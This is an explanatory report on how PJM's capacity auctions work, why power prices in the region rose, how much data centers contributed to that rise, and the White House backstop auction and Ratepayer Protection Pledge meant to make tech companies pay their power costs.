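# The White House plan to make data centers pay for new power plants in PJM

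## How PJM buys power plant capacity and charges customers for it

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of 13 states asked PJM Interconnection, the company that runs the largest electric grid in the United States, to hold a one-time auction for new power plants. Winning suppliers would get commitments of up to 15 years, and data centers that had not arranged their own supply would pay the cost. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve PJM's rules, accepted most of the resulting plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months. On October 29 PJM filed an amended version that would open bidding on March 1, 2027 (*PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, PJM Inside Lines, 2026).

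PJM buys power plant capacity in regular auctions, each covering one year. The proposal would add a second, very different purchase.

### What PJM does

For most of the twentieth century, American electric utilities built their own power plants to supply their own customers. *Low-Energy Fridays*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, explains that this left a lot of equipment idle most of the time, and customers could have to pay for expensive power while a neighboring utility had cheaper power to spare. About 30 years ago, FERC wrote rules for regional organizations that let many utilities trade in one wholesale market. PJM, whose initials once stood for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, is one of them. Utilities join voluntarily, and PJM must stay independent of them.

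PJM's territory now covers Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states: Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland, Delaware, Virginia, West Virginia, North Carolina, Ohio, Michigan, Indiana, Illinois, Kentucky and Tennessee. PJM (2026) puts the population at 67 million. PJM directs the flow of power over 88,417 miles of high-voltage lines, runs the wholesale markets and plans new transmission. It does not own power plants or bill households. Utilities and independent companies own the plants, and distribution companies, whose service areas PJM calls zones, own the local wires.

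Plant owners in PJM sell energy and capacity separately. Energy is the electricity itself, which they sell a day ahead or in real time. Capacity is a commitment to be able to supply power when the grid needs it, and owners collect payment for it even if their plants seldom run. In its lay guide, *Capacity Market (RPM)*, PJM compares capacity to a shopping mall's parking lot, which must be big enough for Black Friday but has empty spaces for much of the year. Customers who agree to cut their use on request can also sell capacity.

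PJM pays for capacity separately because some plants run only in the few hours of highest demand, and their owners cannot cover fixed costs from energy sales in those hours. Economists call this shortfall "missing money", a term the Congressional Research Service uses in *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025).

### From a demand forecast to a price

PJM begins each auction with a forecast of peak demand. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), by staff of New Jersey's utility regulator, describes statistical models that estimate demand in each zone from past meter readings, weather, economic growth and the spread of equipment such as electric vehicles. Utilities then report large additions that the models would miss, including most of the forecast data center demand. PJM now treats an addition of 50 megawatts (MW) or more as firm only if the customer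 has put up money and has a service, construction or long-term supply commitment. It may leave projects that don't qualify out of the forecast.

Next, PJM works out how much capacity it needs to limit shortages to one day in ten years, a planning rule whose unclear origins go back to papers from the 1940s. Its model simulates 40,300 years using 31 years of real weather, and adjusts the reserve (the capacity above peak demand) until shortages occur on an average of 0.1 days a year. For June 2028 to May 2029, the reserve was 20% of peak demand.

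Plants break down, run out of fuel or depend on the weather, so PJM counts capacity in accredited megawatts. It compares each class of plant with an imaginary plant that never fails. If adding 100 MW of eight-hour batteries would reduce expected shortages as much as adding 70 MW of the imaginary plant would, the batteries get a credit of 70%. Gas plants lose credit partly because severe cold has knocked out many of them at once. One utility group called the method a "black box" in a FERC proceeding, but a consulting firm that PJM hired to examine it judged it generally reasonable.

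The reliability requirement combines forecast peak demand, the reserve and the average credit plants receive. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a requirement of 156,013 accredited MW, or 0.9401 accredited MW for each megawatt of forecast peak demand, which implies a forecast peak of about 166,000 MW. Adding the 20% reserve gives roughly 199,000 MW of plants at full rated output, and applying an average credit of about 78% gives 156,013 accredited MW. The requirement is smaller than peak demand because accredited MW count only part of a plant's rated output.

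An auction also needs buyers who will pay only so much. Most electricity customers pay retail rates that shield them from wholesale shortages, so they have little reason to say what reliability is worth to them. PJM draws a demand curve on their behalf. Lahvis and colleagues give its three corners:

| Capacity bought, as a share of the reliability requirement | Price on the curve |
|---|---|
| 99% or less | The maximum price |
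| 101.5% | Half the maximum |
| 106% | Zero |

PJM ties the maximum price to the cost of building a new gas-fired combustion turbine. It takes 1.15 times the yearly revenue an owner would need to build one, then subtracts three quarters of what the owner would earn from energy and related services. The result cannot fall below 0.2 times the revenue needed. In the last three auctions, a temporary price collar has overridden both ends of the curve.

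The demand curve is steep near the requirement. Going from 99% to 101.5% of the 2028/2029 requirement takes only about 3,900 MW but halves the price, so a modest change in the forecast can change the bill for the whole region. The curve is still less steep than the one PJM used before 2007, which was a vertical line at 115% of peak load. FERC accepted the sloped curve in 2006, partly because steadier prices should make plants cheaper to finance and partly because sellers would gain less by withholding supply.

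Plant owners then submit offers, each stating the lowest price at which the owner would accept the obligation for the year. Nearly all existing plants must take part. PJM tests whether the market could meet demand without a given owner and the two largest other suppliers. The capacity market has failed this test in nearly every auction since 2007. When it fails, PJM limits what the owner can ask for its existing plants. The limit roughly equals the costs the owner would avoid by shutting the plant, minus the plant's expected earnings from energy.

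PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and works upward until the total meets the demand curve. Every accepted seller receives the price at that point, whether its plant is fifty years old or not yet built. In the auction for 2025/2026, the price was $269.92 per megawatt-day across most of the region. PJM's independent market monitor put the 2025 avoidable costs of a combined-cycle gas plant at about $149 and those of a solar plant at about $79. Many owners of existing plants therefore received far more than they needed to keep them open.

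Economists have argued about this design for decades. Its defenders say that owners need the margin to recover their fixed costs, and that a single price encourages them to offer at their true cost. Critics object that a price high enough to attract a new plant also raises payments to all existing plants. Paying each seller its own offer would not automatically remove that extra cost, because sellers would try to guess the clearing price and bid just below it.

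Capacity can clear at a higher price in an area if transmission lines cannot carry enough power into it. If there are too few offers to reach the demand curve, PJM accepts every offer at or below the maximum price, pays that maximum and still ends up short of capacity, as it did in its two most recent auctions.

A winning seller is committed for one delivery year, which runs from June to May. PJM normally holds the auction about three years ahead to leave time for construction. Earlier delays have shortened that gap, and the July 2026 auction took place only about 23 months before its delivery year.

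### What the price means for one plant

PJM quotes capacity prices in dollars per megawatt-day, the payment for one accredited megawatt for one day. The July 2026 auction cleared at $325. PJM's auction report also gives that price as $256.75 per megawatt of full rated output, which implies a credit of 79% for the combustion turbine that PJM uses as its reference. For a 500 MW plant with the same credit, the owner's income from capacity would be:

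500 MW × 0.79 × $325 × 365 days = about $46.9 million a year

At the 2024/2025 price of $28.92, the same 395 accredited megawatts would have brought in about $4.2 million.

### From PJM's bill to the customer's

PJM recovers this money from load-serving entities, the utilities and retail suppliers that buy wholesale power for end customers. Each one pays its zone's capacity price multiplied by its share of the zone's capacity obligation. A load-serving entity that owns plants, or has contracts with them, can offer them into the auction and use the proceeds to offset its bill, so the $16.4 billion value of the last auction overstates what customers will pay. Some utilities secure enough capacity outside the auction for all the customers in their area, but PJM's rules effectively prevent this wherever customers can choose among competing suppliers.

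Homes and businesses pay the capacity charge through their retail rates, usually after a delay. The charge is one part of the wholesale cost of electricity, along with energy and transmission, and wholesale costs are only part of a retail bill.

Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, while states regulate retail sales, local distribution and the construction of power plants. FERC decides whether PJM's market rules are likely to produce "just and reasonable" rates, and PJM then runs the auctions. State regulators decide how retail rates reflect the resulting costs.

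Under this split, PJM can send a load-serving entity a larger bill because data centers are growing in the entity's zone, but PJM cannot make the entity collect that money from the data centers rather than from the households it also serves. When PJM filed its first version of the plan, it acknowledged to FERC that success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

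### Why one year may be too short

Who takes the risk of building a plant depends on the state. In Virginia and West Virginia, for example, utilities still own plants. Regulators review forecasts of need, approve projects and set rates that let the utility recover the cost from its customers over decades. New Jersey, Maryland and Pennsylvania are among the states that opened generation to competition in the late 1990s. Independent companies own most of the plants there, and customers can choose their supplier. These companies have no captive customers, so they rely on market revenue and whatever contracts they can sign.

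Current estimates put the cost of a new gas plant at up to $3,000 per kilowatt, compared with $1,100 as recently as 2022 (Lahvis et al.). At the higher figure, a 500 MW plant would cost $1.5 billion. The $46.9 million from the last capacity auction is about 3% of that, and the owner can count on it for only one year. Energy sales would bring in more, perhaps much more, but a lender has to consider what capacity will sell for in later years, and recent prices have ranged from $28.92 to more than $330 per megawatt-day.

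PJM now says the one-year commitment does not bring in enough new supply. In a May 2026 paper, it said its market was built for slow, predictable growth in demand, plants that took roughly three years to build, and investors who were content with annual auction revenue. The paper also described a "credibility trap". High prices are supposed to attract investment, but they also hurt consumers, so governments step in to hold them down, and investors then stop believing that high prices will last (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM To Lead Market Reform Effort To Support Generation Investment and Reliability*).

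There is some reason not to blame the one-year term alone. PJM bought more than its target reserve in every auction for the delivery years from 2018/2019 through 2026/2027, even though New Jersey's regulator had argued in the 2000s that fluctuating annual prices could never support the financing of new plants. Demand grew slowly in most of those years, which made the target easier to meet than it is now. Annual prices can probably keep a well-supplied grid going, but they probably do much less to get expensive plants built quickly for customers who may not turn up.

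A plant owner could in principle get certainty by selling capacity under a long contract. Retail suppliers are poorly suited to signing one because their customers can leave. The companies that supply New Jersey households on the default plan commit to doing so for only three years at a time. When the state tried to sponsor new plants in 2011, it therefore made the local distribution companies sign 15-year contracts at fixed prices. Federal courts struck the program down.

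A 15-year commitment moves the investor's risk to whoever has to keep paying. If the data centers in the forecast never arrive, or leave after five years, someone still has to pay the plant owner for the rest of the term. Lahvis and colleagues think longer commitments may be necessary but warn that existing ratepayers could end up carrying that risk.

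## Why electricity prices rose in PJM and how much data centers contributed

Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up from $43.5 billion the year before, according to market monitor figures reported by Utility Dive (2026). Energy made up 60% of the 2025 total and cost 51% more than in 2024. Capacity made up about 16%, but its cost rose 262%. Transmission made up 22%, and its cost rose 4.5%.

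Energy added about $13.6 billion to the total, and capacity added about $8 billion. Energy prices depend on demand, the weather and the price of natural gas, and the capacity auctions do not set them. The 2025 figure understates what capacity now costs because customers paid the low price from the 2024/2025 auction until the end of May 2025. The higher prices that followed apply to all of 2026.

### The last five auctions

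PJM gives these results for the whole region. The total cost is the price multiplied by the capacity bought in the auction. The reserve columns also count capacity that some utilities secured for themselves.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Reserve obtained | Target reserve | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% | +2.7 points |
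| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% | +0.7 points |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% | +0.3 points |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% | −5.1 points |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% | −5.3 points |

The price rose ninefold between the first two of these auctions because most of the spare supply disappeared, although PJM met its target in both. In the 2024/2025 auction, owners offered about 8,500 accredited MW more than PJM bought. In the next auction, they offered only about 1,000 MW more, and the price moved up the steep part of the demand curve. The price collar has held prices down since then. PJM's simulation of the 2028/2029 auction without the collar gives a price of $554.72 for most of the region.

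PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) put the first shortfall, in 2027/2028, at 6,623 accredited MW. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) gives 6,517 MW, because PJM subtracted from the requirement 106.5 MW of demand from customers who had committed to use less when prices rise. The 2028/2029 shortfall was 6,831 MW. PJM says a shortfall of this kind means it would operate with thinner reserves and more risk, not that it will be unable to serve customers.

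As of December 5, 2026, PJM had scheduled the 2029/2030 auction for December 9, with a maximum price of $337.83. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) puts forecast peak demand at 171,916 MW, 3.6% more than the forecast for the previous auction.

Consumer advocates want PJM to delay its capacity auction. In August, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked PJM to prevent excessive prices in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). It pointed out that PJM was introducing stricter vetting of large loads for its next forecast, usually finished in February, and that data centers were finding it harder to get local approval. In November, state advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. Advocates from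 Maryland and four other states then took the request to FERC. PJM replied that the auction should go ahead, citing the price cap and the disruption a delay would cause, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

### The market monitor's estimates

Most claims about what data centers have cost PJM's customers trace back to Monitoring Analytics, the company that serves as PJM's independent market monitor. It reruns each auction with different assumptions, compares the results with the actual outcome, and publishes these reruns in batches. Its *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) was the second batch for that auction, and the seventh, in June 2025, dealt with data centers.

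For the data center rerun, the monitor takes data centers out of the forecast of peak demand, including both those already running and those PJM expects by the delivery year. With less demand, the auction clears at a lower price, and the monitor counts the difference in total payments to suppliers as the effect of data centers.

| Delivery year | Cost the monitor attributes to data centers | Share of the auction's total |
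|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/2027 | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/2028 | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/2029 | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | $29.4 billion | 46% |

Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, emailed Utility Dive the figure for the last year and the four-year total just after the July 2026 auction, before the monitor had published its full analysis.

The price cap limited the actual bill in the last three auctions, which narrowed the gap between that bill and the one in the rerun. The falling share therefore does not mean that data centers matter less each year. The monitor says their effect on the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 auctions would have been larger without the cap.

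Much of the estimated cost comes from data centers that had not been built yet. An opinion piece in RTO Insider quotes the monitor's finding that forecast data centers alone raised payments in the 2025/2026 auction by 115%. If some of those projects are never built, customers will still have paid the higher price.

Even so, data centers don't explain the whole increase. Subtracting the $9.3 billion the monitor attributed to them from the 2025/2026 total leaves about $5.4 billion, still more than twice the cost of the previous auction. The Dominion zone, mostly in Virginia, had been securing its own capacity and rejoined the auction that year, which explains some of the remaining increase but not all of it.

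### How far to trust the $29.4 billion

The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, wrote in *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) that data centers had imposed $23 billion of capacity costs on existing customers over the first three auctions in the table above. But $23 billion is the increase in all payments to capacity suppliers, including payments made to serve data centers. Utilities that own plants also earn some of the money back. Households and other businesses must therefore have lost less than $23 billion, though the monitor's totals do not show how much less.

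Rerunning an auction also means assuming that plant owners would have behaved the same way. PJM warns that its own simulation of an auction without the collar has this problem, because it does not know how offers would have changed. The problem is bigger when estimating the effect of data centers, because their demand has been building for years. Without them, prices would have been lower, and owners might have closed some plants that are still open. In that case, data centers raised prices by less than the rerun suggests.

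Other changes could also have lowered the price. When supply barely covers demand, removing any one of several pressures makes a large difference, and the separate effects can add up to more than the total cost. In 2024 the Organization of PJM States, which represents the region's utility regulators, studied two Talen Energy plants that were to stay open under special reliability contracts. It estimated that leaving them out of the next auction's supply would raise costs by about $14.5 billion, almost as much as the entire 2025/2026 auction cost, Utility Dive reported. PJM has since entered some plants with such contracts at a price of zero and credited the revenue to customers.

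PJM (2024) also objected to the monitor's choice of reruns in an earlier batch, arguing that the monitor had ignored some of its own recommendations. PJM said that if it had used those recommendations instead of the rules FERC approved, the 2025/2026 auction would have cleared at the maximum price across the region.

Data centers are still a substantial factor. PJM disagrees with the monitor on many points, but in its own shortfall report it calls the rise in forecast demand the primary driver of the shortage and data centers the main reason for that rise. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) likewise found that data centers made up almost all of the large additions that utilities had reported for PJM's 2025 forecast. The monitor's figures are best read as a rough estimate of how much lower the auction bills would have been with the same plants and no data centers.

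The monitor therefore wanted PJM to count only the data centers running on June 1, 2026 in the auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030, and to buy capacity for the rest separately. PJM still included forecast data centers when it held the first of those auctions in July. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026), which has backed a complaint that the monitor brought at FERC, says PJM already has the authority to control how it connects large loads, and that existing customers pay unreasonable prices for less reliable service if PJM does not use it. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor accepts that a rule for new data centers would leave the effect of existing ones in place.

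### Why supply did not keep up

Rising demand would have mattered less if owners had built enough plants to meet it. In the auction for 2028/2029, forecast peak demand was about 1,375 MW higher than a year earlier, mostly because of large loads. Covering that growth takes roughly 1,290 accredited MW, but new plants and expansions added 525 MW, down from 774 MW the year before. Owners also offered about 3,500 MW less coal capacity, mainly because of planned closures. Total supply in the auction still rose, largely because PJM gave gas plants more credit for the capacity they already had.

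The US Energy Department emphasizes closures like these, and PJM's figures partly support this account. About 54 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) of plants retired in the region between 2011 and 2023, which PJM compares to losing the whole New York grid. Most of the pressure to close came from environmental rules and cheaper competitors, and new gas plants filled much of the gap. Because demand was flat, the region could let its surplus shrink without much trouble, but the surplus was gone by the time the data center boom arrived. The retirements explain why PJM had so little spare capacity. They do not on their own explain a ninefold price increase between two auctions, because they were spread over more than a decade in which capacity prices mostly stayed low.

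Critics of PJM blame the time it takes to connect a new plant to the grid. PJM says it has fixed this and that delays now come later in the process. About 57 GW of projects have finished PJM's studies and have signed or been offered a connection agreement, but many are not being built. Since 2020, developers have terminated signed agreements for about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas. Local permits caused 29% of the changes to construction schedules that PJM has tracked since 2023. Gas turbines and large transformers now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months, while a very large data center can be ready in 12 to 18 months.

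PJM, which is defending its own record here, says that a plant due to open by June 2027 had probably applied for a connection between 2015 and 2021. It uses this to show that developers made their decisions long before prices rose, but the dates also show how slow PJM's old connection process was. If PJM had connected plants faster in those years, more of them might have been finished before costs went up and turbines became scarce. The new process should take one to two years, but it came too late to help with the auctions in the table.

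Stricter accreditation also contributed to the price increase. PJM estimated that its current accreditation method, first used in the 2025/2026 auction, and related rule changes cut supply in that auction by about 2,600 MW. PJM calls this a small part of the decline in supply and a correction to figures that had been too generous, since the change removed no physical plants. But the demand curve is steep enough that a 2,600 MW cut can raise the price a lot.

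Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) go much further in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*. They spent six months rebuilding the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers. They conclude that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and that PJM's auction design and modeling are the main reason bills have risen. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because the firm shares its method with subscribers and keeps the live model for paying clients. Some of the same dollars are probably also in the monitor's total, since overestimating the capacity needed raises costs most when supply is already tight, so the two figures can't be treated as separate shares of the bill.

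Forecasts have a similar effect because PJM pays for capacity based on the demand it expects. That demand is hard to predict, since developers often ask several utilities for connections before deciding where to build. Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, warns that local opposition has led to the cancellation of some major projects and could make future growth less certain (Utility Dive). Staff at New Jersey's regulator say investors are reluctant to build because they can't tell how much demand will arrive or how PJM will change its market rules (Lahvis and colleagues). Uncertain forecasts can therefore raise capacity prices without convincing anyone that a new plant is a safe investment.

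PJM also cites the price collar as a cause, saying it kept some offers out of the 2027/2028 auction. About 810 MW of offers above the cap went unsold, equal to an eighth of that year's shortfall.

### What reaches a household bill

At the 2028/2029 capacity price, an electricity supplier pays about $9.30 a month for each kilowatt a household is expected to use when demand on the grid peaks, compared with about 80 cents at the 2024/2025 price. A home that uses 3 kW at the peak would account for about $28 a month instead of $2.50. Utility Dive reported that Peter Cavan of the energy company Unison Energy expected the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer to rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028.

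The effect on household bills depends on the state. In Maryland, where households can choose their supplier, suppliers pass on higher auction prices as their contracts come up for renewal. After the 2025/2026 auction, the state's consumer advocate estimated that bills could rise by 2% to 24%, depending on location. The range is partly due to differences in local capacity prices.

Utilities in Virginia still own power plants, so a higher auction price raises both what they pay for capacity and what they earn from selling their own. Their customers mainly pay the difference. Customers become less protected as data centers add demand that the utilities' plants cannot cover.

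The one-time purchase of new plants proposed in January, known as the backstop auction, would act on only one part of these bills.

| Part of the bill | Share of PJM's wholesale cost in 2025 | What the backstop auction would change |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 60% | No direct charge, though new plants could lower prices once they are running |
| Capacity | About 16% | Adds the cost of the new plants, while extra supply could lower later auction prices |
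| Transmission | 22% | No direct change |
| Local wires | Outside wholesale cost | No direct change |

The cost of local power lines can be a large part of a household's electricity bill. Replacing old poles or repairing storm damage can raise the bill even in a year when capacity prices fall, and charging data centers for new power plants would not reduce those costs.

### Who pays for the new power lines

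A data center may need a new high-voltage line or substation as well as a share of a power plant. The local utility usually adds the cost of the line or substation to its general transmission rates, so the data center pays a share in proportion to its demand and the utility's other customers pay the rest. Utility Dive reported that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined transmission projects approved in 2024 to connect data centers and found that ordinary ratepayers in PJM will cover the projects' cost.

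Transmission has contributed little to the recent rise. Transmission costs increased 4.5% in 2025, or about $600 million, which was less than a tenth of the increase in capacity costs. But utilities recover the cost of a line over decades, and much of the transmission that data centers require has not been built yet. The market monitor expects data centers to affect other customers partly through higher transmission costs.

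PJM's planning figures for the 2029/2030 auction show that in certain emergencies, neither the Dominion zone nor the ComEd zone around Chicago could import all the power it would need. The import limit for ComEd fell by 68% in one year. PJM attributes this to growing demand, particularly from data centers, and to changes outside its region. New transmission lines can fix this kind of problem. For example, new transmission between Pennsylvania and the Baltimore area helped raise the import limit for southwestern Maryland by 37%. But customers have to pay for such lines, and the backstop auction covers only power plants.

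Splitting the cost of new power lines fairly is hard. A line built straight to one data center clearly serves that customer. A new regional line may also replace old equipment or bring cheaper power to a whole state, in which case it is reasonable for other customers to pay part of the cost.

### When more demand lowers rates

Growth in electricity demand can lower everyone's rates if it doesn't require new equipment. Suppose a network delivers 10 million megawatt-hours a year and costs $1 billion a year to maintain, or $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data center uses another million megawatt-hours a year without requiring new equipment, the cost falls to about $91 per megawatt-hour.

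There is some evidence that this happens. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), E3, the consulting firm that examined PJM's accreditation method, reports cases where rates rose the most while demand fell. It says Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a similar pattern across the country, except in the PJM region. These are comparisons between places, so they can't fully separate cause and effect. Falling demand leaves fewer sales to cover fixed costs, but high rates can also drive customers away.

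The benefit depends on the system having spare capacity, which PJM no longer has, and on the new customer paying the costs it adds. Old and new plants in PJM earn the same price for capacity, so extra demand also makes existing capacity more expensive. A data center there could lower the average cost of local wires and still raise its neighbors' bills through the capacity charge.

Results from elsewhere, where PJM's rules don't apply, are mixed. E3 also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found retail rates rose slightly, on average, in a group of US counties after their first data center arrived. E3 cautions that more research is needed to determine how today's much larger clusters of data centers affect rates. In its own analysis, E3 lists load growth, primarily from data centers, among the causes of the 2025/2026 capacity price increase.

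## Trump's demand that technology companies pay their own power costs

On January 12, 2026, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he never wanted Americans to pay higher electricity bills because of data centers, and that the companies building them must "pay their own way", according to Quartz. He wrote that his administration was negotiating commitments with major technology companies and would have much to announce in the coming weeks. Microsoft would go first, he said, with "major changes" that week, but he did not say what they were.

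Electricity had become an election issue by then. Power prices were rising faster than overall inflation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Tech Giants Must Bear Cost of Data Center Electricity* (2026), and the November elections would decide control of Congress. Trump (2026) blamed his predecessor, Joe Biden, for an increase of more than 30% in the average household's utility bills, while Trump's opponents blamed his energy policies. The timing in PJM doesn't fit either explanation very well. The first of the expensive capacity auctions took place under Biden, in July 2024, but customers began paying for it under Trump, in June 2025.

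The administration also wanted data centers built quickly, but voters were turning against them. In July, Trump told a gathering of executives and governors, "You have to convince your community" (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*). New York's Democratic governor had ordered a one-year ban on building large data centers. Florida's Republican governor had signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households.

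Cheaper power might not win over voters who oppose data centers. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers. Only 15% of those opponents mentioned higher bills or energy costs as a reason, while half mentioned the effect on resources.

Trump's demand was probably less of a burden on the companies than it seemed. They were already trying to get power from every source they could find (Ma and Tang, 2026, *Trump says he’ll make tech firms pay for power. They’d love to*). A company that is short of electricity may gladly pay extra for a new plant, particularly if that gets its data center running sooner.

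### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft published its commitments the next day in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). It promised to ask utilities and state regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. It also promised to pay for the transmission lines and substations they needed, as it said it already did, and to contract in advance for its electricity. Microsoft called it unfair and politically unrealistic to ask the public to help pay for AI's electricity when technology companies are so profitable.

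Microsoft gave some evidence that it was already paying its own power costs. It had contracted for 7.9 GW of new generation in the grid region that covers much of the Midwest, more than double its current consumption. It was also supporting a separate rate for very large customers in Wisconsin. Neither example comes from PJM. Microsoft's electricity commitments include no explicit promise to pay for power it orders but does not use. Microsoft can ask for higher rates, but regulators decide whether to approve them.

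The steps Microsoft listed also would not guarantee its goal of keeping its data centers from increasing anyone else's electricity prices. They would cover the cost of serving Microsoft, but in PJM a data center can pay that full cost and still make its neighbors' power more expensive.

### Three meanings of "pay their own way"

A data center could cover its own power costs by paying the same price per unit as everyone else. It could instead pay the extra cost its demand causes, such as the full cost of a new power plant. It could also compensate other customers for the higher market price they pay because of its demand.

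Suppose a region's existing customers need 10,000 MW of capacity, which costs $100 per megawatt-day. A data center that needs 100 MW arrives before anyone can build a plant for it, and the price rises to $110. A new plant would need $250 per megawatt-day.

| Meaning | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the ordinary rate | 100 MW × $110 × 365 days | $4.0 million |
| Pay for the new plant | 100 MW × $250 × 365 days | $9.1 million |
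| Compensate other customers | 10,000 MW × $10 × 365 days | $36.5 million, on top of its own bill |

The third amount is by far the largest because the higher price applies to all the capacity that existing customers buy. If the new plant opens and the price falls back to $100, there is no extra cost left to compensate.

If the data center pays only the ordinary rate and someone orders the new plant anyway, other people have to pay more than $5 million a year. The backstop auction is an attempt to make data centers pay that cost, which is the second meaning of Trump's demand. It would not refund what other customers have already paid through higher capacity prices.

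PJM's price cap complicates the third meaning. In the last two auctions the price had already reached the cap, so another data center in the forecast would have increased the shortage rather than the price. Other customers would have paid the same rate for less reliable service, and it is hard to say what compensation they should get.

Among the AI companies, Anthropic has come closest to promising the third kind of payment. It said it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and work to bring new generation online to match their demand. Until that generation is running, it said, it would work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" the effect of its demand on prices. Making that estimate would involve the same difficulty as the market monitor's reruns of PJM's auctions.

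### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Trump announced a broader agreement, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in his State of the Union address on February 24. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (2026). Anthropic was not among them. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) has five clauses.

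In the pledge's first commitment, companies agree to "build, bring, or buy" the generation and electricity needed for their new demand and to pay the full cost. The power must come from plants that are "new or otherwise additive". The pledge has no definition of "additive", so a company might be able to count an old plant it saved from closing. The commitment also has no deadline. Since a data center can open years before a new gas plant, a company could rely on the existing supply in the meantime and still keep this promise in full.

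The clause also does not require the new plant to be in the same grid region as the data center, or to produce power when that grid is short of power. A company might buy as much solar energy over a year as its data center uses and consider its demand met, although this would do little to help PJM on a freezing night.

In the second clause, companies agree to pay for all new upgrades to power lines and other delivery equipment required to serve their data centers, including "adequate network upgrade costs". The pledge has no formula for deciding what share is adequate when a regional line also serves other customers. The clause covers only new upgrades, and customers in seven PJM states are already paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made for data centers between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania.

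Under the third clause, companies agree to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and to pay them whether or not they use the electricity. Klaus and MacCarthy consider this crucial to protecting other customers, and cite an estimate by the market research firm Sightline Climate that as much as half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 might not materialize.

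This clause is the most relevant to a 15-year commitment to a power plant, but it has no minimum contract length, minimum payment or deposit. Those terms would have to come from the negotiations. A company that abandons a project before agreeing to a rate would seem to owe nothing under the clause, even if PJM had already counted the project in its forecast.

The fourth clause covers local jobs and training and has no direct effect on bills. In the fifth, companies agree to coordinate with grid operators and to make their backup generators available during shortages "whenever possible". This could help PJM get through a few dangerous hours, but the companies would largely decide what is possible.

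None of the pledge's five clauses provides a way to compensate households for higher market prices. In the broader introduction, companies agree to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Trump went further in the proclamation he issued on the day of the signing, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). He wrote that the companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. The word "guarantee" does not appear in the pledge.

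The Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy regulators, expects the companies to struggle to keep such a guarantee. In the Chicago area, the default rate for households that have not chosen a supplier rose by 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, adding roughly $100 to $200 a year to most households' bills. The local utility attributed the increase mainly to the 2025/2026 capacity auction. The nonprofit does not blame data centers alone, so the companies would not owe the whole amount even under the third meaning.

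### Who can enforce it

The pledge has no penalties, and Trump's proclamation assigns no agency to check whether companies keep it. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the pledge was probably unenforceable at the federal level. Lena Moffitt, who runs the environmental group Evergreen Action, said ratepayers had no way to verify the companies' promises.

Supporters see the voluntary approach as an advantage. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that favors limited government, said companies should be free to choose between adding generation, paying for grid upgrades and negotiating rates. His comments appear in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), along with statements from the companies. Amazon's cloud computing chief called the commitments "an important baseline", and OpenAI's chief operating officer said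 the company would pay its own way so that local bills did not rise.

The White House has responded to the doubts about enforcement by recruiting more signatories. On July 23, it announced that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had joined. The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* lists more than 300 organizations and argues that everyone who sets, charges or pays power prices has now made a commitment.

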